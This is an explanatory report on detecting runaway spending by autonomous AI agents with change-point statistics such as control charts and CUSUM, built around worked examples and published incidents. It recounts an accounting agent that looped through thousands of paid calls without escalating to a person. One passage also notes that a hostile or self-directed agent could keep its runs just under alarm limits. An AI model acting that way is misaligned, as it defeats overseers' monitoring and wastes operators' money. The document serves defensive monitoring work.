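# Detecting runaway resource use by autonomous AI agents with change-point statistics

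## Runaway agents and the idea of change-point detection

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics that uses data arriving over time to detect a change in the underlying process soon after it happens. Factories have used such methods since the 1920s to find a worn tool or a bad batch of material before too many faulty parts leave the line.

Change-point detection may have a new use with AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing the next action, often with nobody watching. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a step is one model call or tool call within a run. Almost every step costs money. Model providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes, and the tools may charge too. An agent that goes wrong can therefore keep spending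 until something stops it. Runaway resource use is a lasting rise in an agent's consumption that its task does not require, whether accidental or intentional.

An incident made public in September 2026 shows how quickly a runaway agent can spend money. A large financial-services company had set an agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger, with permission to read and change the internal billing databases. The agent came upon a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the formatting tool it called to deal with the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another without stopping or passing the record to a person, and each attempt set off more paid calls. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The incident is described in *AI risk and resilience*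 (2026), a report from Google's security company, Mandiant. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for the trade news site Help Net Security in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold the incident step by step in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

These figures work out at more than four calls a second, roughly three dollars a call and over $800 a minute. A full day at that rate would have cost about $1.2 million. Churchill doesn't give the agent's normal call rate, but it must have been far lower. A simple rule such as "more than a hundred calls in a minute" would probably have raised an alarm within the first minute, provided that it counted calls as they happened. More sophisticated statistics add little when usage rises this sharply. Churchill argues for a spending ceiling, checked before every paid call, which would have been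 enough here. But a ceiling has to be high enough to allow the most expensive legitimate task, so an agent can waste a good deal of money without reaching it. Statistical detection might help catch that waste.

### How consumption escalates

The simplest form of escalation is a sudden jump, in which consumption rises between one run and the next and stays at the higher level, for example because someone has switched the agent to a more expensive model. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), a guide to the AI agent OpenClaw, notes that token use per task normally stays manageable but can surge after a misconfiguration, an attack or abnormal behaviour by the model. In one attack it describes, tampered add-ons made the agent retry failed actions in cascades, and token use rose to six or seven times its normal level.

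The accounting agent fell into a loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) define an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or hand-offs to other agents without an effective stopping condition. In one project they examined, the code calls a model and checks whether the reply requests a web search. If it does, the code adds the request and a tool message to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model, so each pass tends to cost more than the one before. The programmers set no timeout or limit on the number of rounds, so the cycle ends only when the model stops requesting tools.

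Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 code repositories with an automated tool and confirmed 68 such flaws in 47 projects. That is a small share, but the tool analyzes only source code, so it misses agents that loop for reasons not visible in the code. To find those, an operator has to monitor the agent's resource use while it runs.

Consumption can also multiply when an agent splits its task among sub-agents, which may do the same in turn. If every agent starts three others, the third generation has 27 members, all using resources at once. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 110 reports of failed or missing budget controls from the public issue trackers of agent software, 63 of them confirmed overruns. Retry loops account for 27 of the 110 reports, growth of the text that the model rereads at each call for 13, and delegation to sub-agents for 11. Two people sorted the reports independently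 and agreed only moderately on which cause to assign, and Khan chose projects partly because they were already known to have such problems. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how common each cause is, though they are good evidence that each recurs.

A gradual climb in token use is harder to notice. Many agents send the whole history of their work back to the model at every step, so each step uses more tokens than the last. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes disrupting automated scam systems by making them use up tokens, reports measurements of a deliberate case. In one experiment, the agent rewrote and criticised the same piece of work for 50 rounds, and each version went back into the prompt with its critique. The agent had used 6,976 tokens after 5 rounds, or about 1,400 a round, and 1,333,546 after 50, so the last 45 rounds averaged more than 29,000 each. From round 15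 on, every call reached the model's input limit of 32,768 tokens, so the calls stopped growing but stayed at that maximum.

In another experiment in the same paper, three agents kept reactivating one another. Each round used between 5,023 and 7,251 tokens throughout, but the total grew steadily because the agents kept starting new rounds. A monitor tracking tokens per round would have missed the problem, while one tracking tokens per run could have caught it.

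### Outliers and change points

All these forms pose the same statistical problem. Observations arrive one at a time, and their distribution may change at an unknown time. After each observation, the monitor must either sound an alarm or wait for the next one, based only on the observations so far.

Suppose an agent matches supplier invoices to purchase orders, one invoice per run, and a monitor records the cost of each run. Four past runs cost $0.70, $1.30, $0.70 and $1.30, so their mean (average) is $1.00. The standard deviation measures how far runs typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance. Every run here lies $0.30 from the mean, so the standard deviation is $0.30. The mean and standard deviation describe the centre and spread of normal consumption, and together they form a baseline with which the monitor compares new observations. A real baseline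 would need far more than four runs.

Now a tool starts to fail on first use, the agent has to do much of its work twice, and from run 41 on the average run costs $2.00. Run 41 is the change point, when the distribution of the monitored quantity changes. Statisticians often write ν (nu) for the change point and T for the observation at which the alarm sounds. If T comes before ν, the alarm is false. An alarm at run 30, for example, would be false because the agent was still working normally. The detection delay is T − ν + 1, so an alarm at run 46 has a delay of six runs, counting both run 41 and run 46. The excess spend is what the agent consumes above its baseline from the change point until someone stops it. If the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds, the excess is about $6, but a company with a thousand agents using the same faulty tool would lose about $6,000 over the same six runs.

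It is tempting to reduce all this to asking whether the latest run cost too much. That is a test for an outlier, a single value far from the rest, and it answers a different question. Consider two stretches of nine runs by the invoice agent, with costs in dollars:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier, no change | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
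| A lasting rise, no outlier | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The run that cost $2.20 is four standard deviations above the baseline mean, perhaps because the invoice had forty pages. The next run is back in the normal range, the nine runs average exactly $1.00, and the agent has not changed. After the lasting rise, by contrast, no single run stands out. The most expensive one, at $1.60, is two standard deviations above the mean, and if costs are normally distributed, about one in six of a healthy agent's runs will cost $1.30 or more.

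The evidence of a rise comes from the runs taken together. If runs vary independently, the average of nine has a standard deviation of $0.30/√9, or $0.10. An average of $1.30 is then three standard deviations above the expected $1.00, and chance alone would produce an average at least that high in only about one in 740 stretches of nine runs.

In an ordinary statistical test, a researcher collects the data, tests once and accepts, say, a 5% risk of a false positive. A monitor that accumulates evidence in effect tests again after every observation, with no planned end, so under most practical rules it will eventually raise a false alarm. Designers can control how long that takes, so they rate a monitor by its mean time to false alarm, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The usual factory rule sounds an alarm whenever one observation falls more than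 three standard deviations from the mean. A normally distributed observation has a 0.27% chance of doing so, which gives a mean time to false alarm of about 370 observations. For an invoice agent that completes 100 runs a day, that is one false alarm roughly every four days. Wider limits would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

Part of the delay comes from the data a monitor receives. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud service logs an agent's call within minutes, but the cost of the call appears in the billing data a day later. No monitor of billing data could have saved any of the $50,000, because the whole episode lasted less than an hour. The accounting agent's loop also appears to have taken place inside a single run, so a monitor that receives one figure per finished run would have received nothing until the damage was done.

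### From the production line to the agent

Change-point methods come from industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs devised the control chart in the 1920s. Telephone engineers had to bury amplifiers underground, where repairs were expensive, and had found that readjusting a manufacturing process after every bad result made quality worse. Shewhart's chart plots each measurement against a centre line and two limits, and engineers look for a cause only when a point falls outside the limits or the points form an unusual pattern. In the 1940s Abraham Wald, working on American war research, developed the sequential test, in which an inspector examines one item at a time and then accepts the batch, rejects it or examines another item. This usually takes fewer items than a test with a fixed sample size. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM (cumulative sum),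 which adds up deviations from the baseline and resets to zero whenever the sum would turn negative, so that a long normal past cannot mask a recent rise.

An agent that repeats one kind of task is much like a production line. Its consumption varies from run to run for many small reasons that are not worth investigating, and Shewhart attributed this kind of variation to common causes. Occasionally something specific goes wrong, such as a corrupted record or a broken tool, and the effect often lasts until someone fixes the problem. Shewhart attributed this second kind of variation to special causes, and the purpose of a control chart is to tell the two kinds apart. In both settings, either mistake costs money, because a needless stop interrupts useful work and a missed fault continues to do harm.

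Agents resemble manufacturing processes less closely in their stability. A lathe makes the same part all day, and engineers bring it to a steady state before they rely on a control chart's limits. An agent's tasks vary in difficulty, its users change what they ask for, and its provider may replace the underlying model.

An agent's resource use has no fixed target, unlike the diameter of a bolt, which an inspector can check against the designer's specification. Nobody specifies how much an agent should use to reconcile a ledger, and a run that uses three times the usual amount may be a hard case that the agent handled well. A monitor can therefore give evidence that consumption has changed, but whether the task called for the change is a separate judgement.

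The classical theory also assumes that the cause of a change, such as tool wear, does not react to the detector. This may not hold for AI agents. An attacker who has taken control of an agent might keep every run just under the alarm limit, and an agent with its own aims and some information about the monitor could in principle do the same.

Agents are also fast. When an alarm sounds on a factory floor, an engineer looks for the cause, and the line can stop or keep running for a few minutes without great loss. With the accounting agent, a ten-minute delay in responding would have cost more than $8,000.

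Can a monitor that measures only an agent's resource use raise an alarm early enough to save most of the money, without raising so many false alarms that people stop responding?

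## What agents' resource data look like

A rise in resource use is easy to detect if a healthy agent uses nearly the same amount every time, and harder to detect the more its use normally varies.

### What a monitor can meter

The most detailed record is a log of every model call. At JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, coding agents reach their models through an internal gateway. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 3.1 million calls from about six weeks of the gateway's logs. Each entry gives the time, the agent, the model, the number of tokens and the charge, but not the purpose of the call.

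Providers charge different prices for different types of tokens. Output tokens are the text the model writes, and input tokens are the text it reads. Much of the input is text the model has read before, so providers store the processed text temporarily in a cache and reuse it at a discount. The *Usage and Cost API* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives customers separate counts for uncached input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache, and output.

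Besides tokens, an operator can count an agent's tool calls, some of which carry their own charges, and its machine time. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes agents that run machine-learning experiments. One kind of research campaign cost roughly $120 to $200 in model charges, not counting the processors that ran the experiments. A monitor that tracked only tokens would miss an agent that left those processors running for days.

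When an agent starts sub-agents and the log treats every child task as a separate run, each run may look normal while total resource use multiplies. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agents' costs, describes logs that also record which agent made each call and which agent started that agent. The operator can then count the child tasks' resource use toward the run that began them.

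The same quantities can arrive at different intervals:

| Interval | What one observation covers | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One model call or tool call | A loop inside a run, while it is happening | The normal value changes as the run proceeds |
| Minute | All activity in that minute | Bursts of calls, multiplying sub-agents | Mixes runs that are at different stages |
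| Run | One complete attempt at a task | A lasting rise in the cost of a task | Shows nothing until the run ends |
| Day | The day's usage or bill | Charges that other records omit | Also rises when the agent simply has more work |

Anthropic's service reports token use by the minute, hour or day, but it reports dollar costs only by the day. Charges for running code appear only in the dollar figures. To find the cost of each run, an operator must log the tokens used in every call and multiply them by the token prices.

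Total resource use by a person or team is a poor substitute for resource use per run. Agarwal and colleagues grouped engineers' weeks by number of commits (saved code changes). Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. The engineers used agents for many kinds of work, so a tenfold rise in one person's weekly total might not indicate a runaway agent.

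### Why tokens and money diverge

In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million Claude Opus 5.5 tokens cost $4 as ordinary input, $5 when written to the cache for five minutes, $0.20 when read from it, and $20 as output. An output token therefore costs as much as 100 tokens read from the cache. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58 without caching. It costs about $0.43 if 40,000 of the input tokens are read from the cache.

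The largest part of an agent's cost differs between systems. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost of an agent using the model Kimi K3. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A cache failure can thus raise the bill while the token count stays the same. Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 sends 100,000 tokens of history with a call. The history costs 2 cents if it comes from the cache and 40 cents at the ordinary input price. A slow tool could cause the difference by keeping the agent waiting until the cache expires. A monitor that tracked each type of token separately would detect the change, but one that tracked only the total would not.

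A fall in prices can hide a rise in consumption. Each of these token types costs half as much on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Opus 5.5. If an operator switched from Opus to Sonnet and the agent then used twice as many tokens of every type, the bill would stay the same.

The cost of a run also depends on the software around the model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave the same machine-learning job to several coding agents. At list prices, a run on the same model cost $0.08 through an agent called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider served much more of pi's input from cache.

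Token counts and spending mostly agree as long as the setup stays the same. At JetBrains, ranking engineers by tokens and by charges gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two measures diverge when the model, the cache or the prices change. Because a monitor is meant to detect changes, it makes sense to track both. The running example uses money because the operator wants to reduce spending.

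### How much identical runs vary

In April 2026 Bai and colleagues published a study of agents' token use. They gave 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, to agents built on eight models. Each agent tried each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, agents used about 7 million more tokens on the problem that took the most than on the one that took the fewest. A monitor that didn't account for the task would flag many runs on hard problems as faults.

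Most of an agent's repeated runs on the same problem stay within a modest range, but a few go far outside it. Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of an agent's four runs on each problem by the cost of the cheapest. The ratio averaged about 2 over all 500 problems, but runs on the same problem differed by up to 30 times.

The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, but accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Normal consumption therefore includes some waste, and so does any baseline built on it.

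Agents' forecasts of their own token use are a weak baseline for a monitor to judge runs against. Bai and colleagues had agents inspect a problem and estimate the tokens they would need. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so even the best set of forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation (0.39²). Every model also tended to underestimate its use. Human judgements of difficulty did not fully predict token use either. Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the category above an hour.

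Measuring chance variation precisely requires more than four repeats. In August 2026 Smékal reported 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each task had twelve written descriptions and three settings for how much the model reasoned, with fifteen repeats of every combination. Smékal measured the spread of the repeats by their geometric standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the logarithms converted back into a ratio. The median was 1.34. At that spread, if log costs are normally distributed, about two thirds of runs of a task that usually costs $1.00 would cost between $0.75 and $1.34.

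Smékal's figures agree with the typical ratio of 2 in Bai and colleagues' study. If log costs are normal, the highest and lowest of four runs lie, on average, about two standard deviations apart, which on Smékal's figures gives a ratio of about 1.34², or 1.8. If all 4,000 sets of four runs had this spread, the largest ratio among them would probably be about 5 or 6. If the ratio of 30 is between identical repeats, as Smékal reads it, it must come from runs that went badly wrong or from tasks with a much wider spread.

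### The log-cost scale and the running example

Smékal also found that when the average cost of a task doubled, the standard deviation in dollars slightly more than doubled (the slope on logarithmic axes was 1.08, where 1 would mean exact proportion). A fixed dollar limit therefore cannot suit both cheap and expensive tasks. If one task costs $0.10 on average with a standard deviation of $0.03, and another costs $10 with a standard deviation of $3, an extra $0.30 is ten standard deviations for the cheap task and a tenth of one for the expensive task.

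Taking logarithms removes most of this difference. Log cost, the natural logarithm of a run's cost, turns equal percentage rises into equal steps. A 10% rise adds ln 1.10, or about 0.095, whether the run used to cost ten cents or ten dollars. If the spread is proportional to the cost, the standard deviation of log cost is the same for every task. With a slope of 1.08, it is about 20% larger for a task that costs ten times as much.

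The invoice agent can now have a more realistic baseline. Let its median run cost $1.00, so that the centre of its log cost is ln 1 = 0, and let its spread equal Smékal's median. The standard deviation under the baseline, written σ (sigma), is then ln 1.34 = 0.293. The mean is now about $1.04, because expensive runs pull it above the median, and the standard deviation in dollars is about $0.31, close to the earlier $0.30. To standardise a run, the monitor divides its log cost by 0.293. Here is what three lasting rises look like on that scale:

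| Rise in cost | New median | Rise in log cost | In units of σ | Healthy runs that cost at least the new median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.10 | 0.095 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 30% | $1.30 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 19% |
| 100% | $2.00 | 0.693 | 2.37 | 0.9% |

A 10% rise is practically impossible to spot in a single run, and even a doubling leaves the typical run below the usual three-sigma limit of $2.41. A sixfold surge, like the one in the OpenClaw attack, is more than 6σ and would stand out immediately. The log scale is only for detection; excess spend is still measured in dollars, because ten wasted dollars are the same loss whatever the task.

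The example assumes that log costs are independent from run to run and roughly normal, with constant variance. Data from real agents can violate each of these assumptions.

Runs are not independent when they share a cache, a tool or a provider. An agent's standard instructions may still be in the cache if it starts soon after the previous run, but after a long pause they are billed at full price. A slow or faulty tool can also affect a whole morning's runs. High costs then come in clusters, and a monitor that adds up evidence across runs will raise more false alarms than it would if the runs were independent.

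Log costs may also form two groups, one for successful runs and one for failed runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that required edits in several places. Failed repairs used between 33% and 440% more input tokens than successful ones, depending on the agent. If cost rose in the same proportion, log cost would shift by between 1σ and almost 6σ in the running example. Harder bugs cost more and fail more often, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a single normal curve may badly understate how often an agent that sometimes fails will have a very expensive run.

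σ varies. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares repeated reviews of the same code changes by three models. For two of them, more than 94% of the remaining variation in cost came from differences between the code changes, and less than 6% from chance differences between runs. For the third, a Qwen model, chance accounted for about 30%. The length of the job may also matter. Five repeats of one long campaign in *AlphaLab* used between 74 and 97 million input tokens each, which suggests a σ of only about 0.12, although five runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

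Smékal's own figure comes from exact repeats of five tasks by one model. Real invoices differ in length and difficulty, and pooling different tasks widens the spread. Smékal stopped every run at 120 model calls or $4, so the data contain no extreme runaways. An earlier limit of 60 calls had stopped 112 runs, and 108 of them finished successfully when Smékal doubled the limit, so an unusually long run can be healthy. The value 0.293 is a plausible starting point until an operator can estimate one from the agent's own runs.

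### Growth within a run

A monitor of steps faces a further difficulty, because even a healthy agent usually resends its growing history at each step, so its consumption rises during every run. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If each step adds t tokens, step k sends about k × t tokens, and the total input after n steps is

t + 2t + 3t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2.

If an agent resends its full history at every step and each step adds 1,000 tokens, it sends 10,000 tokens at the tenth step and has sent 55,000 in total. At the fortieth step it sends 40,000, and the total is 820,000. Four times as many steps have used about fifteen times as much input.

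Measurements in *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) show the same pattern. Agents explore street-level images to work out where they are, and every step adds an image and some text to the history. Gemini 3 Flash's median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth, an average increase of about 800 a step.

The earlier a large addition to the history arrives, the more tokens the run uses. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for this. If one part of a run adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow, those calls read n × g extra tokens in total. Suppose a tool returns a 5,000-token document during a run of 40 steps. If it arrives at step 3, the remaining 37 steps read 185,000 extra tokens, compared with 10,000 if it arrives at step 38.

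A monitor must therefore compare each step with the normal value for that position in the run. Assume steady growth between the two figures for Gemini 3 Flash. A call with 17,000 input tokens is then ordinary at step 20 but twice the expected size at step 10. With one average for all steps, the monitor would find nothing odd about the oversized call at step 10, and would raise an alarm towards the end of every long healthy run. Using past runs, the operator can instead estimate a centre μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ of the log consumption at each step k. The monitor then standardises a new value xₖ as

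zₖ = (ln xₖ − μₖ)/σₖ.

This correction is imperfect. Few runs reach the later steps, and those that do tend to be the difficult ones, so the baseline is least reliable where a loop is most likely to appear. Consecutive steps are also far from independent, since one long document enlarges every later call. Monitoring how much new text each step adds may work better because it removes most of that dependence, but new text also arrives unevenly. When Bai and colleagues followed one repair step by step, the cost of rereading the history rose smoothly, while sharp peaks appeared whenever the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote code. And if the agent shortens its history to save tokens, a call's position in the run no longer determines how large it should be.

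A forecast for the individual run might replace the average for each position. Ouyang and colleagues trained a statistical model on past runs to predict a run's token use and revise the prediction after every call. In tests with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the statistical model's average error before the run began was 144,000 tokens, barely better than the 152,000 of the agent's own forecast. During the run, its average error in predicting the remaining use was 80,000 tokens, against 126,000 for the agent. The revised forecasts are more accurate because they account for what has already gone wrong. In one code repair, for example, the predicted total rose after a failed check. This helps with budgeting but makes the forecasts awkward to use for detection, because in a runaway run the forecast would climb along with the spending and the gap between them could stay small.

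## How the detectors work

The classical detectors all work on the standardised log costs. Let xₜ be the log cost of run t divided by 0.293. While the agent is healthy, xₜ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lasting rise in cost adds a constant, δ (delta), to every later value, which is 0.33 for a 10% rise and 0.90 for a 30% rise.

Each detector reduces this series to one number and raises an alarm when that number passes a limit. The detectors differ mainly in how much of the past data the number reflects. Only upper limits matter here, because the aim is to catch excessive resource use.

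### Shewhart and EWMA charts

A Shewhart chart stores nothing between runs and alarms when xₜ > 3, which for the invoice agent means a run that costs more than $2.41. A healthy run passes that limit with probability 0.00135, so the mean time to false alarm is 1/0.00135, or about 741 runs. Adding a lower limit, as factories usually do, would reduce this to about 370 runs. After a rise of δ, a run passes the upper limit with probability P(Z > 3 − δ), where Z is a standard normal variable, and the mean detection delay in runs is one divided by that probability.

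The chart tests each run separately, so it would raise no alarm after ten runs in a row at $1.80, even though together they would be very strong evidence of a change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this weakness "information loss" in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps a fading memory of earlier runs:

Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, with Z₀ = 0.

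The constant λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. If λ = 0.2, the latest run has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. When λ = 1, the EWMA is a Shewhart chart.

The alarm limit depends on how much Zₜ varies when nothing is wrong. For independent runs, the variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights times the variance of one run, which is 1 here. Adding up the squares gives the limit

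L × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] ),

where L sets how many standard deviations of Zₜ the monitor tolerates. The term in square brackets soon approaches 1, and for λ = 0.2 the limit settles at L/3. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, uses L = 2.938, which puts the limit at 0.98. With both an upper and a lower limit, that gives a mean time to false alarm of 465 observations. With the upper limit alone, it is roughly twice as long.

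An EWMA can be slow to detect a rise in resource use after a run of invoices that took unusually few resources to process. Those invoices leave Zₜ below zero, so the rise must bring it back to zero before pushing it towards the limit.

### CUSUM and the likelihood ratio

CUSUM avoids this problem by discarding the credit. Its formula follows from asking, for each run, how much better a rise of δ explains the cost than the baseline does. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability density of xₜ after the change divided by its density before. For normal data the densities are proportional to exp(−(xₜ − δ)²/2) and exp(−xₜ²/2), so the logarithm of the ratio is

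xₜ²/2 − (xₜ − δ)²/2 = δxₜ − δ²/2 = δ(xₜ − δ/2).

A run is evidence of a rise if its value xᵢ is above δ/2, halfway between the old mean and the new one, and evidence against a rise if xᵢ is below δ/2. The log-likelihood ratios of independent runs add, so if the change happened at run s, the total evidence by run t is δ times the sum of (xᵢ − δ/2) over runs s to t.

Nobody knows s, so the monitor uses whichever starting point gives the largest total. It does not have to try them all. If the sum so far has fallen below zero, including those runs can only lower the total, and the best starting point must be later. The monitor can then set the sum to zero and carry on. Dividing everything by δ gives the usual form:

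Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with S₀ = 0 and k = δ/2.

The alarm sounds when Sₜ passes the threshold h. The reference value k makes the sum drift down by δ/2 per run while the agent is healthy and up by δ/2 per run after a rise of δ. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture notes by Bourazas (2026), cites George Moustakides's 1986 proof that this choice of k gives the shortest delay for a rise of size δ among all charts with the same mean time to false alarm. The common default, k = 0.5, suits a rise of one standard deviation, which for the invoice agent is 34%.

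The same derivation works for other kinds of data. A monitor that counts tool calls per minute might assume a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant average rate. Bourazas then gives k as the difference between the two rates divided by the difference between their logarithms. To detect a rise from 4 calls a minute to 8, the monitor would subtract 4/ln 2, or about 5.8, from each minute's count. But agents tend to make calls in bursts, so real counts probably vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

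The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure uses the same likelihood ratio, Λₜ = exp(δxₜ − δ²/2), but adds up the evidence for every possible change point instead of choosing the best one:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × Λₜ, with R₀ = 0.

The 1 stands for the possibility that the change came at run t itself. This form makes it easy to find a safe threshold. While nothing has changed, Λₜ averages 1, so the expected value of Rₜ grows by one per run. If the threshold is 741, Rₜ must reach at least 741 to raise an alarm, so a false alarm takes at least 741 healthy runs on average.

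### Ten runs by hand

Suppose the invoice agent works normally for four runs, then a faulty tool raises its typical cost by about half. The ten costs in this example are invented. CUSUM uses k = 0.5, and Shiryaev-Roberts uses the matching δ = 1.

| Run | Cost | Log cost | xₜ | EWMA Zₜ | CUSUM Sₜ | Shiryaev-Roberts Rₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.90 | −0.105 | −0.36 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.4 |
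| 2 | $1.25 | 0.223 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 1.8 |
| 3 | $0.80 | −0.223 | −0.76 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | $1.05 | 0.049 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | $1.60 | 0.470 | 1.60 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 6.9 |
| 6 | $1.35 | 0.300 | 1.02 | 0.44 | 1.62 | 13 |
| 7 | $2.00 | 0.693 | 2.37 | 0.83 | 3.49 | 93 |
| 8 | $1.15 | 0.140 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 3.47 | 92 |
| 9 | $1.65 | 0.501 | 1.71 | 0.95 | 4.68 | 312 |
| 10 | $1.50 | 0.405 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 5.56 | 754 |
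| Alarm above | $2.41 | 0.879 | 3 | 0.98 | 4.77 | 741 |

The first run gives −0.36 − 0.5 = −0.86, which CUSUM replaces with zero. The second run is a little expensive and raises the sum to 0.26, but the cheap third run returns it to zero. The sum climbs from run 5 on, except at run 8, which costs $1.15, a normal amount for a healthy agent, and lowers the sum slightly. The sum passes 4.77 at run 10, a detection delay of six runs. The EWMA and Shiryaev-Roberts also alarm at run 10. The Shewhart chart never alarms, because no single run reaches $2.41.

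The CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened and how large it was. The sum was last zero at run 4, so the change probably came at run 5. Over the six runs since the last zero, the sum has grown by 5.56/6 = 0.93 per run. Adding back k gives a rise of about 1.43σ, or 52% in cost per run. An engineer who receives the alarm can therefore start with the tool updates or prompt changes made just before run 5.

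After the engineer makes a repair, the monitor can restart from h/2 instead of zero so that it detects a failed repair sooner. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives figures for this head start in a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. It cuts the mean delay in detecting a 1σ rise from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the mean time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

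### Shewhart against CUSUM

A fair comparison needs charts that raise false alarms equally often. For CUSUM there is no simple exact formula, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is good enough for most purposes. In the form given by Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, the average number of observations before an alarm is

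ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166.

Δ is the average change in the sum per run, and when it is 0, the formula becomes b². The 1.166 is a correction for overshoot, because the sum moves in jumps and usually passes the threshold rather than landing on it. Setting δ = 0 gives the mean time to a false alarm, and any other δ gives the mean detection delay, assuming the sum was at zero when the rise began. With k = 0.5, a threshold of 4.77 gives about 741 runs between false alarms, the same as the one-sided Shewhart chart.

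| Rise in cost | δ | Chance that one run passes $2.41 | Shewhart: mean delay in runs | CUSUM: average change per run | CUSUM: mean delay in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.37% | 267 | −0.17 | 80 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.8% | 57 | +0.40 | 12 |
| 100% | 2.37 | 26% | 3.8 | +1.87 | 3.0 |

CUSUM has its largest relative advantage at the 30% rise. A single run rarely passes the Shewhart limit, but CUSUM gains 0.40 a run and reaches its limit of 4.77 in about twelve runs. A 30% rise wastes about 31 cents a run, so the average excess spend before an alarm is about $18 with the Shewhart chart and $4 with CUSUM.

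The 10% rise is too small for this CUSUM to detect quickly. Even after the change, the sum tends to drift down because 0.33 is less than k, and it reaches the threshold only when several expensive runs occur close together. Such clusters are more common than in a healthy agent, which is why the delay is 80 runs instead of 741.

When cost doubles, CUSUM is only slightly faster than the Shewhart chart. Siegmund's approximation, which is less accurate for large rises, gives CUSUM a delay of 3.0 runs, while a direct calculation gives about 3.2. For a sixfold surge, the Shewhart chart is faster. Almost every run exceeds its limit, so it usually signals on the first one. CUSUM takes 1.2 runs on average, because about one first run in five adds too little to reach the threshold of 4.77. Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which makes it the best chart for a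 rise of 6σ, or nearly a sixfold increase in cost for the invoice agent.

The EWMA detects changes about as quickly as CUSUM. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives figures for both charts when they are set to 465 observations between false alarms. The mean delay in detecting a rise of 1σ is 10.4 observations for each, and for a rise of 0.5σ it is 40 for the EWMA and 38 for CUSUM. An operator can reasonably choose whichever is more convenient. CUSUM resets and estimates when the change began, while the EWMA gives a running estimate of the current cost level, useful on a dashboard.

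### When the size of the rise is unknown

An operator seldom knows whether the next fault will add 10% or 100% to resource use. A CUSUM tuned to a 10% rise (k = 0.163, with a threshold of about 10.5 to keep the average of 741 runs between false alarms) detects that rise in about 53 runs instead of 80. It detects larger rises more slowly than the earlier tuning does, taking about 15 runs for a 30% rise and 5 for a doubling.

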